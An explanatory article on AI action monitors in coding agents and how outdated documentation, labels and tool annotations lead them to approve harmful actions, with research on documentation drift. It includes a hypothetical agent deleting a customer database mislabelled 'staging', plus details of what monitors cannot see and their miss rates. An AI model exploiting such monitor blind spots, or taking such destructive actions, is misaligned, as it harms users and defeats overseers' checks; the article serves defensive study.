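# When AI action monitors rely on documentation that no longer matches the system

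## What is an action monitor, and when is its documentation out of date?

An action monitor is software that reviews what an AI agent is about to do and decides whether to allow it. Many monitors are themselves language models, and they judge an action partly from written descriptions of the system the agent works on, such as notes on which servers matter or labels on databases. Those descriptions can be wrong, in which case a monitor can reason correctly from them and still allow an action that does serious damage.

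Suppose a company runs an online shop and has a database labelled "staging". Staging is a copy of the system on which engineers rehearse changes, while production is the system that customers use. Last month, during a migration, engineers pointed the shop at this database, but nobody changed its label or the monitor's notes. An agent working on cutting the company's cloud bill now finds the database and asks to delete it. The monitor checks its notes, which also list the database as staging and describe its contents as test data that any team may delete. Because the label and the notes agree, the monitor allows the deletion, which destroys customers' orders. The notes added no evidence beyond the label, because both dated from before the migration.

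### The agent, the monitor and the verdict

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on that text. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use (say, `delete_database` with the name `shop-staging`), and the software around the model carries out the call and returns the result. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a system for running agents that is built around this division, in which the model proposes an action and the host program authorises its execution.

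The monitor acts after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs. It can allow the action, block it or pass it to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited permissions, and needed no review. The monitor reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth verdict, which sends the agent's plan back for repair.

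Monitors of this kind are now common. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model can review actions instead of the user, and this is now the default mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false approval is a harmful or unauthorised action that the monitor allows, and a false block is an acceptable action that it stops. If the engineers had retired an old database but left it labelled "production", the same monitor might have refused a sensible deletion. Whether a verdict is an error depends on what the action would really do and whether anyone authorised it, not on how careful the review was, so the deletion in the shop was a false approval even though every step of the review followed from the notes.

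Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports them as a false-positive rate (harmless actions blocked) and a false-negative rate (dangerous actions missed). In a small test set, a fast first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check re-examined the actions the first had flagged, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The monitor in the shop failed differently, because it detected no danger at all.

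Referring the action to a person does not solve the problem either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Unlike those commands, a request to delete something labelled "staging" does not look dangerous, and a human reviewer who sees only that label has no more information than the monitor had.

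### Reference documents

A reference document is any written description of the system that a monitor uses to judge an action. The main kinds are these:

| Kind | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture document | The parts of a system, and which of them may use which | "Only the billing service may write to the payments database." |
| Context file | Instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of each session, in a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | "Run these tests with `pytest tests/ifds`." |
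| Runbook (at some companies, troubleshooting guide) | Steps for operating a system or handling an incident | "If the queue stalls, restart the second worker." |
| Label | A short marker of what something is, such as "read-only" or a cloud resource tag | `environment: staging` |
| Tool description | An account, for the model's use, of what an external tool does, without the tool's code | "Lists the files in a folder. Changes nothing." |

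People write most of these documents for other readers, such as an on-call engineer or the agent itself, and the monitor then uses them too. For instance, Claude Code's monitor reads the same CLAUDE.md as the agent, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, so an error in that file affects both. This matters because Anthropic built the monitor partly to catch honest mistakes, such as an agent taking a shared resource for a test one. A second reviewer catches that mistake only if it has better information than the agent or is more cautious with the same information.

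A mismatch is any difference between a reference document and the code or the live state, whatever its cause. The live state is what is deployed and running at the moment of the decision.

### Three causes of a mismatch

The shop's label is stale, meaning that it was correct when someone wrote it but a later change made it wrong. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) traces a real instance in pyflow, an open-source framework for analysing programs. Its AGENTS.md gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The command worked until July 2026, when the tests moved to another folder. The maintainers edited the file twice after that without changing that line, so a recent edit to a file doesn't prove that every line in it is current. Mehtiyev and colleagues use "stale" only for lines with this kind of history, and distinguish it from "context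 rot", Treude and Baltes's broader term for inconsistencies between such files and the code.

*Codified Context* (2026) contains a similar case. A specification for combat rules still referred to data fields that a migration had replaced, and the agent routed its damage calculations through the obsolete code. The result looked correct until it failed in testing. In both cases, the agent doing the work, not a monitor, read the outdated text. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers documentation upkeep, treats changes in system behavior that no user asks about as the hardest case, because nothing then prompts anyone to check the document.

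Other documents are wrong when written, often because the author described what the team meant to build. The shop's label would be an example if the team had planned two databases, labelled the first one "staging", and never built the second, so that customers used the first all along. Romeo, Raglianti and colleagues (2024) write in *Capturing and Understanding the Drift Between Design, Implementation, and Documentation* that a design diagram precedes the code and becomes documentation only once it reflects what the developers built. In Dataverse, a platform for research data, they found 25 classes (units of Java code) that appeared in diagrams before anyone had added them to the code. Until then, anyone who read those diagrams as a description of the system would have been wrong about those classes.

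The remaining cause is an unauthorized change to the system, where the document still states the correct intent. Suppose the shop forbids customer data on the staging database because it has weak access controls and no backups, but an engineer pointed the shop at it anyway. As before, the label doesn't describe the live state. But changing it to "production" would make the document match the fault. The next comparison would then find no discrepancy, and customers' orders would stay on a machine without backups. The right repair is to move the shop off that database and leave the label unchanged.

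Comparing a document with the system shows where they differ, but not which of these causes is responsible. Feilkas, Ratiu and Jürgens encountered this problem in *The Loss of Architectural Knowledge during System Evolution*, when they checked the architecture documents of three business systems at the reinsurer Munich Re against the code. Their tool listed every dependency in the code that the documents did not allow. The developers then had to say whether the code or the description was wrong. The researchers corrected any errors in the description and ran the comparison again, for two to four rounds.

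Two findings from one of the systems show why the developers' judgement was necessary. Under the documented architecture, the user interface was not allowed to use the data-access component directly, but the code did so at startup. The developers considered this uncritical because the components that normally fetch the data are not yet present at startup, and the designers had overlooked the need for direct access. In the other case, the code was at fault because it launched transactions through the wrong interface, which caused needless transactions and significantly reduced performance. If the developers had always updated the documents to match the code, they would have made the cause of the performance problem part of the documented architecture. Always changing the code instead would probably have broken the startup.

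Even the developers could not always answer immediately, and some questions went back to the whole team. In a third example, from another of the systems, the developers had used a standard technique that ties the user interface directly to data access. This violated the original specification, which the researchers then amended to allow it. This case is harder to classify because whether the change was unauthorised depends on who in the organisation had the right to approve it, and comparing files cannot establish that.

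The cause of the mismatch between the label and the database hardly matters for the verdict on the deletion. Deleting the database destroys customers' orders in any case, and the monitor needs the live state to detect that. The cause does matter for the repair, and sometimes for later verdicts. If the agent next asks to connect a second service to the same database, the request looks normal from the live state, because one customer-facing service already runs there. Only the document shows that a rule forbids it, so a monitor that relied on the live state alone would miss the violation.

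Freshness checks and reconciliation are therefore different remedies. A freshness check tests whether a document is still current, by its age, its history or a comparison with the system. Reconciliation compares the document with the system and corrects whichever is wrong. The evidence behind a freshness check can be ambiguous even before anyone asks whether the document or the system is wrong. In Teammates, a feedback system for students and teachers, Romeo and colleagues found 11 changes to one class with no matching change to a diagram that shows it. The changes may have touched only internal details, or the diagram may have become outdated, and the edit history alone cannot show which.

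### Erosion and drift

Software engineers have had names for part of this problem since *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) distinguished erosion from drift. Erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which Perry and Wolf compared to removing load-bearing walls from a building. Drift comes from "insensitivity about the architecture", which gradually makes the system less coherent and its form less clear. They associated drift more with systems that are hard to adapt than with disasters, but added that it makes violations easier because it obscures the architecture. The unauthorised change to the shop's database resembles erosion. Neither term fits a label that nobody updated after a legitimate migration, because both describe what happens to the system.

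Later authors have used the terms more loosely. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang et al., 2021) reviewed 73 studies and found the phenomenon under 17 names, including decay, degradation and rot. The most common was "architecture erosion", used in 46 studies. Thirty studies defined erosion, as Perry and Wolf had, by violation of the intended architecture; smaller groups defined it by damaged structure, declining quality or growing resistance to change. The paper adds that the intended architecture is the one the team currently wants, which may differ from the one it first documented. An old diagram that differs from the code is therefore not evidence of erosion if the team has since changed its mind.

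The meaning of "drift" varies more. Rosik, Le Gear and colleagues, in *Assessing architectural drift in commercial software development*, apply it to implementations that diverge from their intended architecture, which includes what Perry and Wolf called erosion. Feilkas and colleagues measure drift by the flaws in the documents and reserve "decay" for violations in the code. Romeo and colleagues use "drift" for the distance between design and code and between code and documentation. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether an author is faulting the code or the document. "Architecture erosion" more consistently means a growing gap between the intended and implemented architectures, while "mismatch" does not specify which side is wrong.

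## How do written descriptions enter a monitor's decision?

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented monitor that judges actions partly from written descriptions. Suppose the online shop uses it, and the agent working on the cloud bill proposes a shell command to delete the database `shop-staging`.

### One deletion in auto mode

Claude Code first compares the command with the user's permission rules, which match the text of commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules first, which block the command, then ask rules, which prompt the user for approval, and then allow rules, which let the command run. None of these rules involve the monitor. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Claude Code then lets through read-only actions and most file edits inside the project folder. The deletion matches no rule and is neither a read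 nor an edit, so it goes to the monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

As Anthropic described the monitor in spring 2026, its fast check answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The slower check reasons before giving a verdict, but its input is the same except for the final instruction. It can therefore correct a hasty reading of a description, but it has no better information for correcting the description itself.

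The monitor applies its written rules in a fixed order. Hard-deny rules block an action even if the user asked for it. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions unless an allow rule or a user message describing the exact action overrides the block. One built-in rule blocks deleting a resource that holds data, such as a database, if the agent didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it. The shop's user asked for a smaller cloud bill and never mentioned `shop-staging`, so under the default rules the monitor should block the deletion regardless of the label.

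The label starts to matter once the company adjusts the rules. Engineers tired of such blocks might add an allow rule in plain English: "Deleting staging databases is fine, because they hold only test data." That rule overrides the block only for staging databases, and the monitor has little except the name to use in judging whether `shop-staging` is one.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually just the name of the rule, and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

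### What the monitor reads

For each check, the monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups), CLAUDE.md, and the organisation's rules and descriptions of its infrastructure. It does not receive the agent's prose or the results of tool calls. Anthropic gives this list for checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the ordinary model requests.

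Anthropic left tool results out of the monitor's input mainly for security, because an attacker can plant instructions in files and web pages. It left out the agent's prose because the agent might talk the monitor into a bad decision. Adding both back made the monitor worse on a test set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A monitor that saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

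The drawback is that tool results also contain the evidence about the live state. If the agent lists the connections to `shop-staging` and finds customer traffic, the monitor receives the command but not the list. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a similar limit for code repositories. The monitor assumes that a repository is private unless its host and name indicate otherwise or something the monitor can read shows that it is public. A message from the user counts as such evidence, but the output of a command that looks up the repository's visibility doesn't, because the monitor never receives that output.

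For most questions about the system, the monitor depends on names, messages and documents. These include CLAUDE.md, which the agent also reads, so an error in that file can mislead both. But Claude Code runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work and gives the monitor the result, and organisations can attach their own notes to a tool's result.

### Entries that describe the infrastructure

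An organisation describes its systems to the monitor in a setting called `autoMode.environment`. The entries are ordinary prose, and Anthropic recommends writing them as one would explain the infrastructure to a new engineer. Some give background, such as the organisation's name and cloud providers. The others fill what Anthropic calls trust slots and sensitivity slots:

| Slot | What the entries name | Default |
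|---|---|---|
| Trust | Repositories, internal domains, storage buckets and services that count as inside the organisation | Only the working repository and its configured remotes |
| Sensitivity | Places that hold personal or confidential data, hosts that count as production, infrastructure that needs extra care | Broad rules of thumb, partly based on names |

An outdated entry has different effects in the trust and sensitivity slots. A trust entry lets the agent send data to a place but does not let it delete things or use credentials there. If the shop hands a storage bucket over to an outside contractor without updating the entry, the monitor will probably allow the agent to send company data to the contractor. An outdated sensitivity entry more often leaves something important unprotected.

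By default, a host or namespace counts as sensitive if its name contains `prod` or `production`, and the agent needs the user's explicit approval to open a remote shell there. This rule would protect an abandoned server called `old-prod` but not a live one called `shop-staging`. Once an organisation lists its production hosts, the monitor uses that list instead of the default, which corrects both errors at first. But if the team later adds a host called `shop-prod-2` without updating the list, the new host is left unprotected, even though the default would have covered it.

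Many users will not write these entries themselves. The command `/auto-mode-setup` has Claude Code draft them from several sources:

- the project's CLAUDE.md, README, configuration files and git remotes
- the user's existing auto mode settings and allow rules
- the hosts, buckets and command names in commands that the agent ran in recent sessions
- with the user's consent, the first word of each command in the shell history, and the names and hosts of other repositories on the machine

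The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit it afterwards. If the README still lists a bucket that the company has given up, the draft may list it too, and correcting the README later doesn't correct the draft. The recent sessions offer some protection, since a host the agent used last week probably still exists. The saved draft also copies Anthropic's built-in environment entries instead of referring to them, so later improvements to those entries probably won't reach that user.

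Claude Code ignores auto mode settings in a repository's own settings files, because a downloaded repository could otherwise supply its own allow rules. The entries are therefore stored in each user's settings or in settings that an administrator controls. I think this precaution is reasonable, but it makes the entries harder to maintain. An engineer who moves the shop to another database can correct the README in the same change, but the entry on each colleague's laptop needs a separate edit.

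The configuration guide gives entries no expiry date and doesn't describe Claude Code rechecking them against the system. The maintenance tools are manual. One command prints the rules in force, and another restores the defaults. A third has a model flag entries that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false blocks, but an untrue entry can have none of these faults.

False blocks prompt people to edit the entries. After blocking several actions, Claude Code offers the setup command to users who have no entries, and the guide treats repeated blocks as a sign of missing context. Such blocks are easy to notice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, though some of those denials were no doubt correct. A false approval caused by an old trust entry produces no message, so people are likely to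 add entries faster than they remove them.

### Published error rates

Anthropic's 0.4% rate of false blocks comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but its 17% rate of false approvals comes from only 52 real actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. That is about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation, the monitor missed 5.7%. All these figures date from spring 2026, when the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

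Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest improvement, though on a different test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and the state of its files. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Better information about the system probably helped, but the changes also included new data-handling rules, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

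None of these figures isolates errors caused by wrong documents. The set of 52 actions is also poorly suited to finding them. If a wrong label made a deletion look harmless to everyone involved, the deletion would not enter the set unless somebody noticed the damage and traced it to the deletion.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

Codex's monitor relies less directly on repository documents. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the proposed action and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. AGENTS.md is not on that list, but the monitor could presumably see its text if the agent opened the file during the session. The monitor can see evidence about the live state in the same way, so if the agent had listed the connections to `shop-staging`, the monitor could have read the result.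 It can also run its own read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

Written descriptions can enter more directly through the monitor's policy. An organisation can replace one section of the default policy with its own text, and individual users can supply a local policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed when the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. A sentence that wrongly describes a database as disposable could therefore affect the decision by lowering the apparent risk, even if it grants no permission.

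Trębacz and colleagues tested this monitor in spring 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped and missed the other 9.7%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real cases, so comparing the two rates is little help in judging which monitor is better. The test also did not separate out errors caused by documents.

OpenAI and GitHub both give AGENTS.md to their code review tools, which comment on proposed code changes but don't decide whether an agent's action may run. GitHub (2026) added the file to Copilot code review in June. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that with such rules, Codex found 98% of the violations it was supposed to find, compared with 58.3% without them.

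A rule in Codex's own repository protects the names of certain events because another product, Codex Cloud, listens for them. If Codex Cloud stopped using those events, a reviewer following the rule would presumably keep objecting to harmless changes. Srikanth advises teams to write rules that describe outcomes instead of function names, which may change, and to narrow or remove rules that keep producing unhelpful comments. As with auto mode's entries, people have to maintain the rules, and unnecessary objections are the main sign that a rule needs updating.

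### Choosing or writing a policy for each task

The monitors above apply much the same written policy to every task. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to choose policies from a library. Each policy has a short statement of its scope and a longer text with the requirements. The model compares the record of an agent's session, including tool outputs, with the scope statements. It then fetches the full text of up to five policies and labels the behaviour safe or unsafe, with a rationale. The tests used recorded sessions, not actions awaiting approval.

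During the second phase of training, RePolicy went from fetching the right policy in about 94.4% of cases to 98.5%. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe behaviour averaged 88.15 out of 100 across six benchmarks. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A version trained without policy selection scored 85.83, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 19 outside systems, scored 84.17.

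Jiang and colleagues point out that choosing the wrong policy can produce a wrong verdict even if the model interprets that policy correctly. An outdated policy could do the same, and the training gives little reason to expect the model to notice. The wrong options in training were policies for unrelated situations and invented decoys. The model could learn to reject these because they covered the wrong situations, but an old version of the right policy would cover the right ones.

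Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google that writes a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the documentation of the available tools, and writes a policy in a small formal language. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the policy might look like this:

`list_transactions@t . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender), amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))`

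The dot means "followed by", and `@t` stores the record of the first call, including its result, under the name `t`. The two predicates are short Python functions that check the proposed recipient and amount against `t`. Software enforces the policy by allowing a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could start a sequence that the policy permits. The agent can't pay anyone before it has listed the transactions, and afterwards it can pay only a person and an amount that appear in them.

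Sapien takes transactions from the live system, but its policy writer learns what each tool does from the tool's documentation. Tiffany and colleagues explicitly assume that the tools behave as documented, and their security results depend on this assumption. They asked whether an attacker with full control of the agent could achieve their goal through any sequence of calls the policy permitted. Depending on the model, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer ones. If the documentation described a tool that deletes records as read-only, a policy could permit the deletion, and these percentages would not reflect the error.

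Some false blocks in the experiments arose because a policy's wording didn't match the live data. In one example, the user's request mentioned "London Luxury Hotel" but the database had "London Luxury", so a check for the full name failed. In another, the user wanted to update a standing order for rent, which the system stored as a one-time payment. The mistaken assumptions came from the request and the policy writer's guesses, not from an outdated reference document, but the mechanism is similar. Overall, agents under Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy.

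### Tools that describe themselves

Some approval rules rely on a description that comes from the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to external tools, and a tool's developer can attach annotations to it that say how risky it is. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists four yes-or-no hints:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if missing |
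|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a missing annotation tends to cause an unnecessary prompt, but a wrong one can remove a prompt that was needed. In VS Code, for example, GitHub Copilot asks for confirmation before using a tool unless the tool is marked read-only. In such a design, the annotation determines whether a call is reviewed at all, and a later monitor can't correct an error in a call that never reaches it.

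Codex also uses annotations to decide which tool calls need approval. According to OpenAI, a call to a tool marked destructive always needs approval, even if the tool is also marked read-only. This rule handles contradictory annotations, but not annotations that are consistent and wrong. Claude Code prompts the user for any tool marked as requiring user interaction, even when an allow rule matches. That marker can only add caution, so if a developer adds it by mistake, the user sees an extra prompt.

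The MCP specification warns that annotations may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and it tells clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule protects better against dishonest developers than against forgetful ones, because a trusted company can add a delete function to a read-only tool and leave `readOnlyHint` set to true.

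## How often do architecture documents differ from the code?

Estimates vary widely because researchers count different things. In open-source projects, roughly 1–4% of the individual names and file paths in documentation are wrong. In the one large study of context-file rules about which parts of a system may use which others, existing code already broke at least 18% of the rules on the day they were written. In a vendor's survey, more than half of companies said their architecture documents did not match the running system.

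### Three systems at Munich Re

Feilkas and colleagues compared documents with code for three business applications at Munich Re, and their figures are unusually detailed for industrial systems. The applications had 317,000 to 495,000 lines, and the company considered them successful and of good quality. Its development process required an architecture document for every project. But outside contractors did most of the development, staff turnover was high, and none of the original developers of the two older systems was still on the team.

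The researchers counted dependencies, meaning places where one piece of code uses another, for instance by calling one of its functions. The last two rows of the table reflect the developers' verdicts on the differences.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Dependencies in the code | 8,254 | 4,385 | 5,388 |
| Dependencies the document did not allow | 994 (12%) | 376 (9%) | 1,039 (19%) |
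| Share of these where the document was at fault | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| Share where the code was at fault | 10% | 28% | 12% |

Most of the differences were therefore flaws in the documents. Each system had about 100 dependencies that were real violations, or 1–2.5% of its total. A monitor that enforced the original documents literally would have mainly flagged code that the developers considered correct.

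But the percentages count places in the code, and one sentence missing from a document can produce hundreds of differences. In system C, the first comparison found 2,238 differences, or 42% of all dependencies. Over half came from the standard technique that ties the user interface directly to data access, and these disappeared when the researchers added one permission to the description. In system A, the developers and researchers resolved about 900 differences by changing or adding eight permissions and adding two components. The original document had 79 permissions, so by that measure about a tenth of it needed work. System B needed 24 such changes to a document with 106 permissions. That document was the most detailed of the three, so it had more statements that could be wrong, but the comparison could also catch more violations in the code.

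Most of the errors were permissions missing from the documents, so the systems looked more modular on paper than they were. This is the more dangerous kind of error for anyone checking whether a component is safe to change or remove, because the document omits some of the code that uses that component.

The developers saw the document as something left over from the design phase and often forgot that it contained a part they should update. They did not attribute its flaws to laziness. System C's team knew its document was outdated but put new features and bug fixes first.

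Three systems from one company, all built on the same Microsoft framework, are a narrow basis for estimating a general rate. The study also relied solely on the developers' judgement to determine the intended architecture. The true gap could be larger than the measured one, because comparing the document with the code misses cases where the two agree but both differ from what the team wants.

### Known differences often remain

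In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, Buckley, Ali and colleagues worked with the architects of five systems at four financial services organisations. Each architect drew the intended architecture and assigned parts of the code to it, and a tool marked the dependencies that the drawing did not allow. All five sessions turned up apparent violations, although a few came from mistakes in assigning the code. The others arose because the architects did not know everything about their own systems, not because the descriptions were old, since they had drawn them minutes earlier.

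At least four months later, no architect had removed more than half of the violations, and two had removed none. None planned to deal with the rest. They cited a lack of staff time, the higher priority of new features, and how deeply the violations had become embedded in the code.

Three of the five architects changed the drawing, while only one changed any code. One architect learned from the team that the code bypassed certain interfaces on purpose, because using them would have made the system much slower. In that case the new drawing was more accurate and the team lost nothing. Another architect accepted some dependencies partly because they were so widespread that removing them would have taken too much work. Five architects are too few to establish a reliable removal rate, but the study does show that a team can know about a mismatch for months and leave it in place. A monitor that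 reads the team's documents during that time can't use what the team knows unless somebody writes it down.

### What practitioners report

Surveys give much higher figures than measurements do. *Improving the Consistency and Usefulness of Architecture Descriptions* (Wohlrab, Eliasson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 93 practitioners, about half of them architects. Among the respondents, 85% knew of inconsistencies between an architecture description and the implementation, and 82% knew of inconsistencies between descriptions. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and through architecture mailing lists and groups, so the sample leans towards people who think about the subject. More importantly, a respondent who knew of a single inconsistency could answer yes, so the 85% is weak evidence of how much of a typical document is wrong.

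Lack of time and lack of knowledge, mainly of the architecture's rules and principles, each came up in 54% of respondents' answers about why inconsistencies arise. In a second survey with 72 participants, 75% agreed that inconsistencies are more likely when a change concerns several teams. The shop's migration would be such a change if one team ran the database and another maintained the monitor's notes.

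Developers seem to rely mostly on each other to notice when code drifts from the architecture. In *We're Drifting Apart*, Anthony, Berntsson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 developers and surveyed 63, most of them Swedish or Italian. Outdated documentation was "a big problem" for 64% of those surveyed. The share was higher among developers with less than five years' experience (72%) than among the rest (58%), probably because newer developers depend more on documents. To detect or prevent drift, 73% reviewed other people's code, but only 19% checked the code against the architecture as part of their release cycle. No interviewee mentioned using a dedicated tool.

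Even so, 87% of the respondents said they were aware when the code drifted from its intended architecture. This figure is hard to interpret, since people can't report drift they haven't noticed. One interviewee said the awareness came only "eventually".

In vFunction's *New Survey* (2025), 56% of respondents said that their documentation was not fully aligned with the architecture in production. Executives reported full alignment more often than practitioners (52% against 36%), and respondents at software and hardware companies reported it more often than those in financial services (63% against 31%). vFunction sells tools for analysing software architecture, so it benefits from high figures for misalignment, and its press release gives neither the sample size nor the method. The 56% is plausible, but mainly because even one outdated arrow in a diagram means that the documentation is not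 "fully aligned".

*Understanding Architecture Erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) examines the causes of erosion, but it can't show how common erosion is because the researchers selected people who were already discussing it. They analysed 80 posts from developer forums, ten survey answers and four interviews. Inappropriate changes to the architecture were the cause mentioned most often (22 times). Lost knowledge was mentioned nine times, and the researchers traced it mostly to staff turnover and poor documentation. In a separate review of 73 studies, Li and colleagues called for more research on how companies detect and address erosion. The industrial evidence is limited, since the two sets of measurements above cover only eight systems.

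### Names that no longer exist

Open-source projects allow much larger samples, because anyone can compare their documents with their code. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched READMEs and wiki pages for names of functions, classes, variables and the like. They called a reference outdated if the name was in the code when somebody last updated the document and had since vanished from the code entirely. They applied this test to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and to about 2,300 projects from Google:

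| Share currently outdated | Popular projects | Google projects |
|---|---|---|
| Individual references | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Documents with at least one outdated reference | 19.2% | 9.7% |
| Projects with at least one outdated reference | 28.9% | 5.4% |

The popular projects had about 220 references each on average, and 3.9% of the references were outdated. These errors cluster in a minority of projects. An even spread would have given almost every project several, but 71% had none. The clustering is even stronger at Google, where the share of outdated documents is higher than the share of affected projects. Tan and colleagues suspect that Google's projects do better because they are generally much smaller and easier to keep up to date.

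The outdated references in the popular projects had been out of date for 4.7 years on average. Tan and colleagues also examined the full history of 800 of these projects and found that 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point. This historical figure and the current one of 28.9% describe much the same projects, but using the historical figure can make the problem look nearly three times as large.

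These figures include some false alarms and miss some outdated documentation. Some flagged references are still useful, such as an installation setting that the code no longer mentions but that some users need. The researchers notified 15 Google projects of outdated references, choosing only projects where they had found at least one real case by inspection. Four responded positively, four called the reports false alarms, and seven had not answered. The test misses any sentence whose names still exist but whose meaning has changed. The figures for the current state also miss any name that disappeared before the document's latest edit, as happened with the test folder named in pyflow's AGENTS.md.

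*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) applied the same tool to context files. It compared the code at the time of each file's first version with the current code. This prevented later edits from hiding old errors, but it excluded references added in those edits. Of 356 randomly chosen repositories, 82 (23.0%) had at least one stale reference, but only 230 of the 18,048 references (1.27%) were stale. Half of the affected repositories had one stale reference, and the worst had 20.

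One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 ambiguous. The genuine ones included the old name of a function that developers had apparently renamed while rewriting a user interface, and a conversion script that was no longer in the repository. If the same share (64%) of all flagged references is genuine, the rate per reference falls to about 0.8%. The rate per repository would also fall, perhaps to between 15% and 20%, because many repositories had only one flagged reference. Treude and Baltes call the 23.0% "a feasibility signal rather than a precise prevalence".

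### Paths and rules in context files

A document can name a part of the code that exists and get everything else about it wrong. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) therefore tested two kinds of architectural statement. A path claim gives the location of a file or folder, such as "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`". A dependency rule restricts what one part of the system may use, such as "code in `core/` must not import from `adapters/`". Their sample contained 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects in ten programming languages.

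#### Path claims

A program collected 41,090 path claims from the context files and looked for each path in the repository as it stood in early 2026. It did not find 2,182 (5.3%) of them. Many of these were false alarms because the program collected anything that looked like a path, including made-up examples, files that appear only after a build, and paths in the user's own project.

To separate these from real errors, the researchers drew a random sample of 180 missing claims from the context files. A language model proposed a label for each one and cited its evidence, and the first author checked the repository and set the final label. A claim counted as an error only if the text presented the path as an existing part of the repository. Of the 180, 76 (42%) met this condition. Multiplying the two rates gives the estimate:

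5.3% missing × 0.42 real = about 2.2% of all path claims

The 95% confidence interval is 1.9% to 2.6%. The same procedure for READMEs gave 12.2% × 0.29, or about 3.5%. Ghimire and Damian consider this difference small enough to regard READMEs and context files as similar, but without the manual check, the rate for READMEs would have appeared more than twice as high as the rate for context files. They also inspected 100 paths that the program had found, and 99 were correct.

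This error rate measures only whether the named places exist. If a file describes `src/client/` as the React front end, the claim passes as long as the folder exists, even if the team has moved the front end elsewhere and now uses the folder for something else. The error rate for everything these lines assert is therefore at least 2.2%.

Of the real errors, 56% were wrong when written. Some documents referred to a planned layout that nobody built, some miscapitalized a file name, and some named files that seem to be made up. The other 44% were stale. In 27 of the 76 confirmed errors, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, which suggests that somebody had moved or renamed the file.

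In the project histories, 1,151 of the 44,732 path claims that were correct when written (2.6%) went stale during the study, at about 1% a month. Developers or their agents fixed 706 of these (61%). Most of the fixes happened in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that moved or deleted the path, and three quarters happened on the same day. The claims that nobody fixed had been stale for a median of 59 days by the end of the study, so people tend to fix a stale path immediately or leave it for a long time. The share of stale claims fixed was 73% in AGENTS.md files, 59% in CLAUDE.md files and 43% in the instruction files for GitHub Copilot.

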